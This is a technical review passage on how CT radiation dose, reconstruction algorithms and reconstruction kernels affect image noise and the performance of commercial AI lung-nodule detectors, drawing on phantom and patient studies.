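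Reconstruction starts from the logarithm of the count, and a small error $\delta N$ changes $\ln N$ by $\delta N/N$. The attenuation measured along each ray therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/N = 1/\sqrt{N}$. Filtered back projection multiplies these measurements by fixed weights and adds them up, so the noise in the image changes in the same proportion. At a fixed tube voltage the number of photons is proportional to the dose $D$, which gives

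$$\sigma(D) = \sigma(D_0)\sqrt{\frac{D_0}{D}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the HU values in a uniform region and $D_0$ is a reference dose. A quarter of the dose doubles the noise, and a hundredth of the dose multiplies it by ten.

Measurements agree well with the rule that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of dose. In *Influence of Sinogram Affirmed Iterative Reconstruction of CT Data*, von Falck, Bratanova and colleagues (2013) scanned a uniform phantom (a test object that stands in for a patient) at 25 to 200 milliampere-seconds (tube current multiplied by exposure time). With filtered back projection, the noise was 10.41 HU at 25 milliampere-seconds, 5.29 HU at 100 and 3.83 HU at 200. The rule predicts 5.21 HU at 100 and 3.68 HU at 200, based on the noise measured at 25.

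The patient's size affects image noise as much as the scanner setting does. At an attenuation of 0.18 per centimetre, four extra centimetres of soft tissue along a ray halve the number of photons that get through, which raises the noise on that ray by about 40%. This is why the European screening recommendations allow a higher dose for heavier people, and why the same protocol produces images of different quality in different patients.

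### Why small, faint lesions disappear first

The contrast-to-noise ratio compares a lesion's brightness with the noise around it:

$$\text{CNR} = \frac{|\text{mean HU of lesion} - \text{mean HU of background}|}{\sigma}$$

In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) used a chest phantom with lungs of about −900 HU, solid nodules of 100 HU and ground-glass (non-solid) nodules of −630 HU. The contrast with the lung is about 1,000 HU for the solid nodules and 270 HU for the ground-glass ones, so at the same noise level a ground-glass nodule has about a quarter of the contrast-to-noise ratio of a solid one.

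Size affects detection because a radiologist or a detector can combine the evidence from all the pixels in a lesion. If a lesion covers $n$ pixels with independent noise, the error of their average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of the lesion's contrast to that error is CNR × $\sqrt{n}$. In a single slice, a 12 mm nodule covers 16 times the area of a 3 mm nodule, so its ratio is four times as high at the same CNR. A 3 mm ground-glass nodule has both lower contrast and a smaller area than a 12 mm solid one, which together make its ratio about 15 times lower.

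The noise in neighbouring pixels is not really independent, though. Back projection spreads the error of each ray over every pixel on its path, and the filter spreads it sideways too. The noise power spectrum (NPS) describes the result. It gives the share of the noise variance at each spatial frequency $f$, from coarse blotches at low frequencies to fine grain at high ones. Independent noise has a flat spectrum. In filtered back projection, the filter amplifies each frequency in proportion to $f$, so it multiplies the noise power by $f^2$. The projections from different angles overlap most at low frequencies, which contributes a factor of $1/f$. This leaves

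$$\text{NPS}(f) \propto f\,|H(f)|^2$$

where $H$ is the smoothing that the reconstruction kernel adds. Noise power is low at the lowest frequencies, peaks in the middle and falls again where the kernel cuts off fine detail.

Most of the signal from a nodule of diameter $d$ lies at frequencies below roughly $1/d$, or 0.2 per millimetre for a 5 mm nodule. Noise at these frequencies looks like a nodule and is hard to remove by averaging. Two images with the same noise standard deviation can therefore differ in how well they show a small nodule. *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture* (2024) notes that the amount and texture of noise both affect the detection of small, low-contrast lesions.

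### How reconstruction changes the noise

With filtered back projection, noise at very low doses can exceed what the square-root rule predicts. In the phantom of Tsuchiya and colleagues, halving the tube current from 160 to 80 milliamperes at 120 kilovolts lowered the contrast-to-noise ratio of a solid nodule from 11.8 to 8.4, about as the rule predicts. But at 80 kilovolts, reducing the current from 160 to 10 milliamperes lowered the ratio from 5.3 to 1.0, below the predicted 1.3. The likely reasons are electronic noise in the detector, which does not shrink with the dose, and rays along which very few photons reach the detector.

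Iterative reconstruction removes much of this noise, partly by making neighbouring voxels more alike. At 25 milliampere-seconds, the strongest iterative setting that von Falck and colleagues tested lowered the noise from 10.41 to 4.70 HU, less than filtered back projection produced at four times the dose. It also made the grain coarser. The most common grain sizes were 0.5 to 1 mm with filtered back projection at 100 milliampere-seconds or more, but the strongest iterative setting shifted them towards 3 to 5 mm, the size of a small nodule.

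The standard deviation therefore exaggerates the benefit. The researchers also inserted virtual lesions, 20 HU darker than the background, and used an image similarity index to estimate how visible they were. By that measure, iterative reconstruction at half the dose matched filtered back projection at the full dose, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the noise measurements imply.

In *Improved image quality with deep learning reconstruction* (2023), a deep learning reconstruction algorithm reduced noise by an average of 33%, 46% and 60% at its three strengths, compared with filtered back projection. By the square-root rule, a 60% reduction would otherwise take about six times the dose. Noise texture depends on the product, probably in part because manufacturers train their networks on different targets. *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality*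 (2025) describes two networks, from GE HealthCare and Canon. One was trained on patient images made with model-based iterative reconstruction, and the other on patient and phantom images made with filtered back projection.

Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, compared newer algorithms from the same two companies at twelve doses between about 0.7 and 20 milligray. They summarised the texture by the average frequency of the noise:

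$$\text{CF} = \frac{\int f \cdot \text{NPS}(f)\,df}{\int \text{NPS}(f)\,df}$$

Canon's Precise IQ Engine removed more noise than GE's TrueFidelity, and the proportion it removed increased as the dose fell. But the remaining noise became coarser relative to filtered back projection, and the images lost fine detail. The texture and resolution of TrueFidelity, GE's deep learning reconstruction, stayed fairly stable, though this may not hold at ultra-low doses. *Deep-learning image reconstruction for image quality evaluation* (2022) found that TrueFidelity's noise was slightly coarser at 0.25 milligray than at 0.75 milligray.

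Changing the reconstruction algorithm is itself an acquisition shift for a detector, because it can change the texture of the noise. A network trained on fine-grained noise has learned to ignore it, but may respond differently to smooth blotches a few millimetres wide, even if the noise has a lower standard deviation.

### Four commercial products at three doses

*Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested four detection products on a chest phantom. The researchers placed a total of 169 artificial nodules (71 solid, 59 ground-glass and 39 part-solid) in the phantom across 60 arrangements. They imaged each arrangement on a Siemens scanner at three doses and reconstructed every scan with two kernels and three algorithms (filtered back projection and two strengths of iterative reconstruction), producing 1,080 image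 sets. The mean dose index was 5.71 milligray at standard dose, 1.76 at low dose and 0.15 at ultra-low dose. The low dose is just above the European range for screening, and the ultra-low dose is far below it.

Each cell in the table gives the results at these three doses in that order, averaged over kernels and algorithms.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity for ground-glass nodules |
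|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung (InferVision) | 0.97, 0.96, 0.88 | 0.89, 0.80, 0.66 | 0.93, 0.87, 0.65 |
| Lung CAD (Siemens) | 0.63, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.52 |
| uAI-ChestCare (United Imaging) | 0.96, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.84 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.71 |
| LungDoc (Shukun) | 0.98, 0.97, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.78 |

Sensitivity fell by only 0.01 for three products at low dose, but by 0.07 to 0.11 at ultra-low dose, where InferRead's specificity also fell by 0.23. The Siemens product started from a much lower sensitivity, but its sensitivity and specificity both improved.

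The missed nodules were mostly faint. At ultra-low dose, the sensitivity of the three more sensitive products fell by 0.19 to 0.28 for ground-glass nodules but by at most 0.03 for solid ones. Even at low dose, it fell by 0.04 to 0.06 for ground-glass nodules, a drop that barely shows in the overall figures. Nodule size had a less regular effect. InferRead's sensitivity fell by 0.11 for nodules up to 5 mm and by 0.15 for those between 5 and 10 mm.

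For the same three products, sensitivity averaged over doses and kernels was 0.04 to 0.05 higher with the stronger iterative reconstruction setting than with filtered back projection. The lower dose reduced sensitivity more for radiologists than for any product. The sensitivity of the four radiologists who read the ordinary slices fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

These effects may not all be due to dose. The researchers lowered the tube voltage from 120 to 100 kilovolts for the two lower doses and added a tin filter at the lowest. Both changes affect the noise, but they also alter the energy of the X-rays and therefore the contrast between materials. Specificity is also hard to interpret for a detector, because a scan has no natural number of lesion-free places. A fall of 0.23 is clearly bad, but it does not translate into a number of extra false marks per scan.

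### When a product finds nothing

Tsuchiya and colleagues tested one product, Fujifilm's Lung Nodule Detection Program, at doses down to the lowest their Canon scanner allowed. They scanned a chest phantom at six combinations of tube voltage and current, and reconstructed each scan in four ways. The table shows the share of target nodules the product found at three of the six settings, and its false marks at the lowest-dose setting.

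| Reconstruction | 120 kV, 160 mA (5.1 mGy) | 120 kV, 10 mA (0.3 mGy) | 80 kV, 10 mA (0.1 mGy) | False marks at 0.1 mGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 84.5% | 61.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Hybrid iterative | 83.3% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 0.8 |
| Model-based iterative | 91.7% | 81.0% | 72.6% | 0.9 |
| Deep learning | 84.5% | 79.8% | 75.0% | 1.3 |

These percentages, which the researchers label "CAD adapt", exclude nodules that Fujifilm does not intend the product to find. Each setting produced 96 nodule images (eight nodules in four locations, scanned three times). Twelve showed 3 mm ground-glass nodules, which are below the product's stated size limit, so the percentages are based on the other 84. The product found no 3 mm ground-glass nodules at any dose, so counting them lowers the 75.0% (63 of 84) to 65.6% (63 of 96).

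The product first identifies the lungs and then searches for nodules inside them. At the lowest dose, images reconstructed with filtered back projection were so noisy that the product could not identify the lungs, so it detected no nodules. Two radiologists, who knew where to look, could still see 62.5% of the nodules in the same images.

The product's output also gave no warning of the failure. It made about four false marks per scan at the highest dose and none at the lowest, so its results at the lowest dose looked like those of a healthy patient. A radiologist would stop trusting the product after seeing many absurd marks, but would have no reason to doubt a clean result. Extrapolating a gradual decline from higher doses would not have predicted the collapse either, since the product still found 61.9% of target nodules at 0.3 milligray.

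Deep learning reconstruction and both iterative methods restored much of the sensitivity. The difference between 75.0% and 71.4% is three nodule images out of 84, which is too small to show that deep learning has an advantage. The main benefit probably came from reducing the noise enough for the product to recognise the lungs. With deep learning reconstruction at the lowest dose, the product had eight fewer hits than at the highest dose. It lost six hits on 5 mm ground-glass nodules, leaving none of them detected, and two on 3 mm solid nodules. All the larger nodules remained detectable.

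Measured image quality predicted these results poorly. At 80 kilovolts with hybrid iterative reconstruction, lowering the tube current from 80 to 10 milliamperes raised the contrast-to-noise ratio of solid nodules from 20.7 to 30.1, because the reconstruction smoothed the noisier data more heavily. But the product's sensitivity fell from 82.1% to 71.4%.

The dose at which detection fails also depends on the product. Chen and colleagues judged that uAI-ChestCare and LungDoc still performed acceptably at 0.15 milligray with filtered back projection and a sharp kernel. Fujifilm's product detected nothing at a similar dose, though it was tested with a different scanner and X-ray beam.

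Both phantoms contained smooth, spherical nodules in motionless, disease-free lungs. Real dose comparisons in patients are rare because a second scan exposes them to more radiation. Jo, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *75% radiation dose reduction using deep learning reconstruction on low-dose chest CT*, avoided a second scan by using a scanner with two X-ray tubes, one of which supplied a quarter of the dose. Data from that tube alone gave a quarter-dose image, and data from both gave the full low-dose image of the same patient at the same moment. In 100 patients, three radiologists found 76.4% of the significant nodules on quarter-dose images with deep learning reconstruction, and 72.2% on full low-dose images with iterative reconstruction. The difference was not statistically significant, and false positives were equally common.

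This is encouraging evidence for radiologists, but the researchers did not run a detector on the images. Only four of the 48 nodules were subsolid, so the study provides little evidence about the faint nodules that the commercial products missed in the phantom. At least one author is affiliated with ClariPi, which makes the reconstruction software.

### Can learned reconstruction erase or invent lesions?

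When the data are noisy or incomplete, many images fit the measurements about equally well. Reconstruction then relies on a prior, an assumption about what images normally look like. A neural network learns its prior from training images, so it could make both errors that Qurashi warns of, by smoothing away a lesion that resembles noise or by turning noise into apparent anatomy.

Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, tested both possibilities for scans with few projection angles. The method alternates between fitting the measurements and removing noise with a network:

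$$x_{t+1} = D\left(x_t - \eta A^{\top}(Ax_t - y)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $y$ is the measured data, and $A$ is the operation that computes projections from an image. The term in the inner brackets is the mismatch with the measurements, $A^{\top}$ projects it back into the image, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The network $D$ then removes whatever it treats as noise.

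The main test used chest CT slices from 40 patients, with 30, 60 or 120 angles instead of 1,000, each at three doses. Abo Oraig inserted small artificial lesions and measured how often the local contrast was higher with a lesion than without one. The learned method did not detect lesions significantly better than smoothed filtered back projection in any of the nine conditions, and it was significantly worse in two. The images were cleaner but had lost much of the lesion signal. With 60 angles at full dose, filtered back projection preserved 31 to 67% of the lesions' contrast, while the learned method and total variation, a conventional smoothing method, preserved 7 to 32%.

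These slices showed little sign of invented lesions. In the four conditions for which the paper gives full counts, the learned method produced 0.24 to 1.38 false lesion-like blobs per slice, compared with 5.8 to 26.8 for filtered back projection. The strongest blobs mostly appeared in the same places with every method, so they probably came from the data rather than the prior.

The result changed when the training images were very different from the test images. In a separate experiment on tiny pictures, a network trained on handwritten digits produced 0.43 false blobs per image when reconstructing pictures of clothing, compared with 0.03 for total variation. This shift is far larger than any between hospitals, so these rates do not apply to CT, but the experiment shows that a prior learned from very different images can create structures that are not in the object.

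Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, found a similar pattern with a smaller shift. They compared restored CT images with reference images patch by patch, and flagged patches that did not match even in fairly coarse detail. They trained a network to sharpen images made with a smooth kernel. When it restored a patient's smooth images, 3.7% of patches were flagged, compared with 6.5% for the same patient's sharp images. The errors included added plaque-like structures, missing subtle features and fat replaced by air. A second network scored better on standard image-quality measures but had more flagged patches, 4.2% and 7.5%, although some of these may be false alarms.

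These methods can erase real structures and invent false ones, and erasing faint lesions seems the more likely problem when the training images resemble the patient's. Neither study tested a hospital's reconstruction product or ran a detector on the restored images. Abo Oraig used one small network and a test in which each lesion's location was given in advance, and 40 patients are too few to rule out rare invented structures. The phantom results of Tsuchiya and colleagues are only a weak check, because plastic lungs contain little of the fine structure that a network could distort. At the lowest dose, the Fujifilm product made 1.3 false marks per scan with deep learning reconstruction and 0.8 or 0.9 with the iterative methods.

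### Why results on noise conflict

One reason is the range of doses. By the square-root rule, lowering the dose from 5.71 to 1.76 milligray in the study by Chen and colleagues multiplies the noise by 1.8, and lowering it from 5.71 to 0.15 milligray multiplies the noise by 6.2 (ignoring the change of X-ray energy). If the researchers had stopped at 1.76 milligray, three of the products would have appeared almost unaffected by dose. "Low dose" can mean either dose, so a study's dose index is more informative than its label.

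The mix of lesions can matter just as much. At ultra-low dose, LungDoc lost 0.02 in sensitivity on solid nodules, 0.01 on part-solid ones and 0.19 on ground-glass ones. The phantom contained many ground-glass nodules, and the overall loss was 0.07. With the same losses on LUNA16's mix of solid, part-solid and non-solid nodules, LungDoc's overall loss would be

$$\frac{933 \times 0.02 + 189 \times 0.01 + 64 \times 0.19}{1186} \approx 0.03$$

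The same product would therefore look more than twice as robust on LUNA16. Differences in minimum nodule size have a similar effect. Jo and colleagues counted only nodules of at least 6 mm, while the smallest nodules in both phantoms were 3 mm.

The reconstruction algorithm often changes along with the dose. Jo and colleagues compared a lower dose and a newer algorithm with a higher dose and an older one, so their result applies to the combination. Tsuchiya and colleagues varied the two separately, and at 0.1 milligray the result varied from 0% to 75% depending on the algorithm. Highton and colleagues added noise to finished images by computer, and noise added this way may not have the right texture.

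Some of the differences between products come from their operating points. LungDoc's sensitivity fell at ultra-low dose while its specificity rose from 0.80 to 0.91. This is consistent with noise lowering all its confidence scores, in which case a lower threshold might recover some of the missed nodules. InferRead and uAI-ChestCare got worse on both measures, and changing the threshold could not restore both.

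The Siemens product improved on both measures, which a shift in scores cannot explain either. It may have handled the tin-filtered beam better, or some added noise may have made the smooth artificial nodules less unusual inputs for it. Chen and colleagues did not test these possibilities, so the improvement is not a reason to expect the product to find more nodules in patients when a hospital lowers the dose.

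## The reconstruction kernel

The noise in a CT image depends on the reconstruction kernel as well as on the dose. Radiologists usually want a sharp version of a chest scan for the lungs and a smooth one for the heart and other soft tissue, so a hospital often has both and could send either to a detector. In the studies so far, changing the kernel had little effect on how many nodules detectors found, but a much larger effect on how software measured and classified them. One commercial product failed to flag two thirds of the scans with an important nodule, mostly for this reason.

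### Detail, noise and edge overshoot

The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes how well an image preserves detail of different sizes. It gives the share of an object's contrast that remains in the image at each spatial frequency $f$:

$$\text{MTF}(f) = \frac{\text{contrast in the image at } f}{\text{contrast in the object at } f}$$

This curve falls at lower frequencies with a smooth kernel than with a sharp one. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured it on a patient's own scan in *A method for measuring spatial resolution based on clinical chest CT sequence images*. They took the HU profile across the edge of the chest, differentiated it to obtain the shape of the blur, and computed the Fourier transform. The MTF dropped to 10% at 0.42 cycles per millimetre with the smooth Siemens kernel B10f and at 0.57 with the sharper B50f. The finest visible stripes therefore narrowed from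 about 1.2 mm to 0.9 mm.

Some kernels raise contrast above its true value. In *A phantom study investigating the relationship between ground‐glass opacity visibility and physical detectability*, Ichikawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2015) tested scanners at Japanese screening centres. With an ordinary lung kernel, the modulation transfer function (MTF) was 0.93 at 0.25 cycles per millimetre and 0.52 at 0.5. With an edge-enhancing kernel, it was 1.33 and 2.04, so details about 1 mm wide appeared with about twice their real contrast.

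The kernel amplifies noise at the same frequencies. *Accurate determination of CT point‐spread‐function with high precision* (Kayugawa, Ohkubo and Wada, 2013) reports noise on one scanner of 2.4 HU with a smooth kernel, 4.2 HU with a standard lung kernel and 8.2 HU with an edge-enhancing kernel. By the square-root rule, reducing the noise from 8.2 HU to 2.4 HU would take about 12 times the dose.

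The kernel hardly changes average density in large, uniform regions, because the MTF is 1 at zero frequency. In *Effect of Hybrid Kernel and Iterative Reconstruction on Objective and Subjective Analysis*, Hong, Kang and colleagues (2018) used a sharp and a soft kernel to reconstruct the same raw scans of 35 patients. Noise in the lung was 96 HU with the sharp kernel and 40 HU with the soft one, but the mean density was −887 HU with both.

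Small objects behave differently because so much of a small object is edge. Consider a simple sharpening filter that replaces each pixel with 1.5 times its own value minus a quarter of each neighbour's value. Apply it to a row of pixels that crosses a soft-tissue nodule in the lung:

| | Lung | Lung next to the nodule | Outermost nodule pixel | Inside of the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −850 HU | −850 HU | 50 HU | 50 HU |
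| After | −850 HU | −1075 HU | 275 HU | 50 HU |

The filter exaggerates the step in density at the nodule's edge, adding a bright rim inside the nodule and a dark one outside, an effect called edge overshoot. It raises the mean density of a nodule five pixels wide (3.5 mm with 0.7 mm pixels) from 50 to 140 HU, but raises the mean only to 91 HU if the nodule is eleven pixels wide. The filter also increases noise by 54% if the noise is independent between pixels.

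The filter's modulation transfer function (MTF) is 1.27 at 0.25 cycles per millimetre and 1.79 at 0.5, slightly below what Ichikawa and colleagues measured for the edge-enhancing kernel. Real kernels work in two dimensions and suppress the finest detail, so their exact values differ, but they still affect small nodules the most.

Smooth kernels cause the opposite error by blending a small object with its surroundings. *In vitro and in vivo optimized reconstruction for low-keV virtual monoenergetic photon-counting detector CT angiography of lower legs* reports that a 2 mm tube of iodine solution in a phantom measured 787 HU with a soft kernel and 940 HU with a much sharper one, at the same dose.

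These errors matter because calcium in a nodule is usually a sign that it is benign. Swensen, Morin and colleagues (1995) saw a sharp kernel lead to a false diagnosis of calcification in a small nodule. They then tested several kernels on four scanners and reported the results in *CT reconstruction algorithm selection in the evaluation of solitary pulmonary nodules*. On two of the scanners, sharp kernels produced bright rims on uncalcified nodules and phantom cylinders.

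A soft kernel can hide calcification. In the study by Hong and colleagues, radiologists saw calcification in 78 nodules smaller than 4 mm with the sharp kernel, but in only 41 with the soft one. The sharp images served as the reference, so some of the other 37 nodules may not have contained calcium.

### Why a sharper kernel need not hide nodules

A noisier image seems likely to hide more nodules, but the kernel amplifies the nodule along with the noise. Ichikawa and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio that includes both effects:

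$$\text{SNR}^2 = 2\pi \int f\, S^2(f)\, \frac{\text{MTF}^2(f)}{\text{NPS}(f)}\, df$$

Here $S(f)$ is the strength of the nodule's signal at each frequency and NPS is the noise power spectrum. With filtered back projection, the kernel $H$ multiplies the MTF by $|H|$ and the noise power by $|H|^2$. The kernel therefore cancels out of the fraction unless it removes a frequency altogether.

Six doctors rated how visible a 6 mm ground-glass nodule was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.22 with the ordinary lung kernel and 4.03 with the edge-enhancing one, at almost the same dose and with the same slice thickness. Across all 13 sets of images, dose alone explained about 70% of the variation in visibility.

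The formula assumes an ideal observer that gives each frequency the best possible weight for the noise in that image. A trained detector's weights are fixed and may suit only kernels like those in its training data. So although a change of kernel preserves most of the information about a nodule, each detector has to be tested to find out whether it still uses that information.

### Detection and classification in 300 screening scans

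Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues ran such a test on a complete product in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*. They used low-dose scans of 300 consecutive participants in a screening trial in Tianjin, China, all made on the same model of Siemens scanner. The scanner produced three versions of each scan: 1 mm slices with a medium-soft kernel (D45f), 1 mm slices with a sharp kernel (B80f), and 2 mm slices with a soft kernel (B30f). The researchers computed a fourth version, with 2 mm slices, from the medium-soft images to vary the thickness without changing the kernel.

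The product was AVIEW LCS from Coreline Soft, a Korean company with which at least one of the authors is affiliated. It processes a scan in three steps:

1. A detector trained on LUNA16 proposes nodules, and further networks remove false positives.
2. Segmentation software outlines each nodule, partly with fixed HU thresholds, and calculates its volume.
3. A classifier uses five density and texture features to label the nodule as solid, part-solid or non-solid. The product also labels some nodules as calcified.

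In screening, the follow-up decision usually depends on one nodule, which Mao and colleagues call the risk-dominant nodule. They defined it as the uncalcified solid or part-solid nodule with the largest solid part, if that part measured at least 30 mm³ (a sphere about 4 mm across). Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the 300 scans contained a risk-dominant nodule.

| | Medium-soft, 1 mm | Sharp, 1 mm | Medium-soft, 2 mm | Soft, 2 mm |
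|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for scans with a risk-dominant nodule | 77.5% | 31.5% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Specificity for scans without one | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Radiologists' risk-dominant nodules found | 87.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Agreement on nodule type | 87.7% (50 of 57) | 17.7% (11 of 62) | 78.2% (43 of 55) | 60.4% (32 of 53) |

With the sharp kernel, the product flagged 35 of the 111 scans instead of 86. The detector still found 91 of the 111 nodules, only six fewer than before. In 58 of the 76 scans that the product missed, it had found the right nodule but labelled it as calcified, which ruled it out as a risk-dominant nodule. Correcting those 58 labels alone would have raised the product's sensitivity to (35 + 58) / 111, or 84%.

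Under current guidelines, a person without a risk-dominant nodule generally has no follow-up scan before the next screening round. A product can therefore fail even when its detector still works. The product's output would not have looked suspicious, because the number of false alarms fell slightly.

Edge overshoot is the most likely cause, although the researchers did not test this. With the sharp kernel, the product classified 46 uncalcified solid nodules as calcified, an error expected when measured density is too high. With the soft kernel, it made the error expected when measured density is too low, classifying 16 solid nodules as non-solid, compared with 8 with the medium-soft kernel at the same slice thickness.

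Mao and colleagues suggest another explanation. The product may have agreed best with the radiologists on medium-soft images because the radiologists had decided the nodule type from images with the same texture. This may have contributed, but it does not explain why the sharp and soft kernels produced opposite errors.

Changes in texture may also have confused the classifier. Erdal, Demirer and colleagues (2019), in *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible at Different CT Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters?*, calculated 28 density and texture features for 23 nodules, each reconstructed in 320 ways. When only the kernel changed, 55% of the comparisons between two neighbouring smooth kernels showed no significant change, compared with only 4% between the smoothest and the sharpest kernel. A classifier that depends on such features can easily fail on a kernel it wasn't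 tuned for.

The soft kernel reduced agreement on nodule type but did not reduce sensitivity at the scan level. This may be partly because a scan counted as correct if the product identified any risk-dominant nodule, even the wrong one. The type results are also weak evidence about part-solid nodules, because each group contained only five. With the medium-soft kernel and 1 mm slices, the product classified one of the five correctly.

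When the slice thickness increased from 1 to 2 mm with the kernel unchanged, sensitivity, detection and agreement on type all fell slightly, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The study did not include slices thicker than 2 mm.

The effect of the kernel on detection was not significant either (p = 0.26), but the detector may still have found different nodules with each kernel. For example, finding 13 nodules only with the medium-soft kernel and 7 only with the sharp one would give this p-value. The sample of 111 nodules is also too small to rule out a real loss of around ten percentage points.

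### Other tests of detection

Earlier studies also found stable detection. *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules* (Hwang, Chung and colleagues, 2010) compared three kernels by running an older commercial system on 36 screening scans containing 231 uncalcified nodules. According to Mao and colleagues, neither that study nor a later phantom study with two systems and 266 nodules found a significant difference in sensitivity. Both counted only whether the systems found each nodule, and by that measure AVIEW LCS would have seemed robust to the sharp kernel.

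Other reconstruction settings can affect detection even when the kernel stays the same. In *Effect of CT reconstruction settings* (2021), Blazis, Dickerscheid and colleagues tested a commercial product on 24 patients' scans, each reconstructed in 16 ways. As iterative reconstruction got stronger, sensitivity gradually fell and precision rose. Smoother images would produce this pattern if they lowered all the confidence scores. A hospital that changes its noise reduction may therefore need to check the operating point even if it keeps the same kernel.

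### Measured size in paired reconstructions

The kernel can also change a nodule's measured size. Soliman (2026) tested this in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, using an open-source RetinaNet detector trained on LUNA16. Soliman ran the detector on soft-kernel (B30f) and sharp-kernel (B80f) versions of the same NLST scans and matched the nodules between the two versions.

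The measured diameters of the 155 matched nodules increased or decreased by an average of 0.27 mm. An increase of that size adds 14% to the volume of a 6 mm nodule. The changes moved 8 nodules (5.2%) across the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold in follow-up guidelines, so the kernel alone could change the advice those patients receive.

The risk was highest for nodules close to the thresholds. In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold (95% confidence interval, 6 to 19%), compared with 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm and none above 10 mm. Soliman counted a crossing only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, the normal variation between repeat scans. He also excluded pairs whose diameters differed by more than 2 mm, to avoid matching two different structures. This exclusion may have removed some real measurement errors, so the true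 rate could be higher.

A kernel can plausibly cause changes of this size. In *The pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation in CT strongly depends on kernels and iterative reconstructions*, a sharp kernel blurred an edge over about 0.6 mm on each side and a smooth kernel over about 1.2 mm. Software that has to place a nodule's boundary within that blur can easily shift it by a few tenths of a millimetre.

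Although a lung kernel produces sharper edges than a soft-tissue kernel, the phantom study *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality of pulmonary nodules* found that it gave larger volume errors at every dose.

Soliman found no significant change in the detector's confidence between the two kernels (p = 0.22). But his analysis includes only nodules that the detector found with both kernels, so it cannot show whether the detector missed more nodules with one of them. If the detector had found 170 nodules with the soft kernel but missed 15 of them with the sharp one, the analysis would have excluded those 15, and the other 155 could still have shown no change in confidence. Mao and colleagues' results are better evidence on detection because they count every nodule in the reference standard, although they come from a different detector.

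### Noise compared with kernel

Soliman also compared the effects of noise and kernel directly. He used software to imitate a lower dose, a different kernel or thicker slices in about 180 LIDC-IDRI scans, changing one condition at a time. Noise lowered the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured size of nodules. The simulated kernel changed the measured size but did not lower confidence.

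The differences between the two effects were very unlikely to be due to chance (p was about $10^{-31}$ for confidence and $10^{-12}$ for size), but these p-values do not show that the effects were large enough to matter to a patient. The detector rarely missed a nodule at the noise levels tested, so lower confidence was a warning sign rather than a measured loss of sensitivity. Most of the nodules were solid, and the phantom results on dose suggest that ground-glass nodules would be affected more.

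Caution is also warranted because most LIDC-IDRI scans are in LUNA16, so the detector's training data probably included many of the test patients. The simulation also treated noise and kernel as more separate than they are in practice. A real sharp kernel raises the noise too, and the simulated kernel changed the noise texture much less than the real pair did.

Even so, the overall pattern agrees with the physics. Lowering the dose adds noise without strengthening the nodule's signal, making the nodule harder to find. Changing the kernel rescales signal and noise together, so the nodule usually remains detectable, but its edge and apparent density change.

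### Kernels from different manufacturers

Each manufacturer designs its own kernels, so their effects on a detector could differ. Soliman examined this with soft and sharp reconstructions of 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. Instead of scoring detection, he recorded the numbers that the detector computes internally for each nodule, at five stages of the network. Subtracting the soft version from the sharp one removes the anatomy and leaves the change caused by the kernel. He averaged this change for each manufacturer and compared the directions with the cosine similarity:

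$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the average changes for two manufacturers. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the stages.

Soliman then trained a simple classifier to distinguish soft from sharp images on scans from three manufacturers and tested it on scans from the fourth. Its area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random sharp image above a random soft one, was 0.94 to 0.98. This was as good as training and testing on the same manufacturer. Toshiba's scans were the hardest to classify, at 0.90.

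Changing the kernel therefore shifts the network's features in much the same direction for all four manufacturers, at least in this detector. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so one manufacturer's sharp kernel could still shift the features much further than another's. The test also did not assess whether the detector missed more nodules or measured them less accurately. A hospital cannot assume that a product that performs well with one manufacturer's sharp kernel will perform well with the others.

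Physical measurements show that edge enhancement varies. Iball and Porter (2026), in *Towards optimized CT lung cancer screening scan protocols*, tested 17 scanner models from five manufacturers against an international standard for measuring small nodules, which limits edge enhancement to 5%. Only six models met the whole standard with a kernel recommended for lung screening. Excessive edge enhancement was among the most common reasons for failure, and most scanners needed a soft-tissue kernel to pass. The Philips scanners were an exception, passing with 22 of the 27 kernels tested.

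Kernels with the same name can perform differently on different scanners, even those from one manufacturer. The Siemens kernel Br40 met the standard on the go.All scanner but enhanced edges too much on the Force and the X.cite. *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening* therefore matched kernels by comparing their measured MTF and noise power spectrum. Bl57f, a Siemens kernel commonly used for lung images, failed the standard in those tests because of its edge enhancement and its uneven resolution within and between slices.

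Two scanners of the same model can also differ. Iball and Porter tested two Canon Prime SP scanners with the same protocol. One met the standard, but the other failed because its resolution was too low towards the edge of the image. They recommend testing every scanner in a screening programme individually.

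## Slice thickness and pixel size

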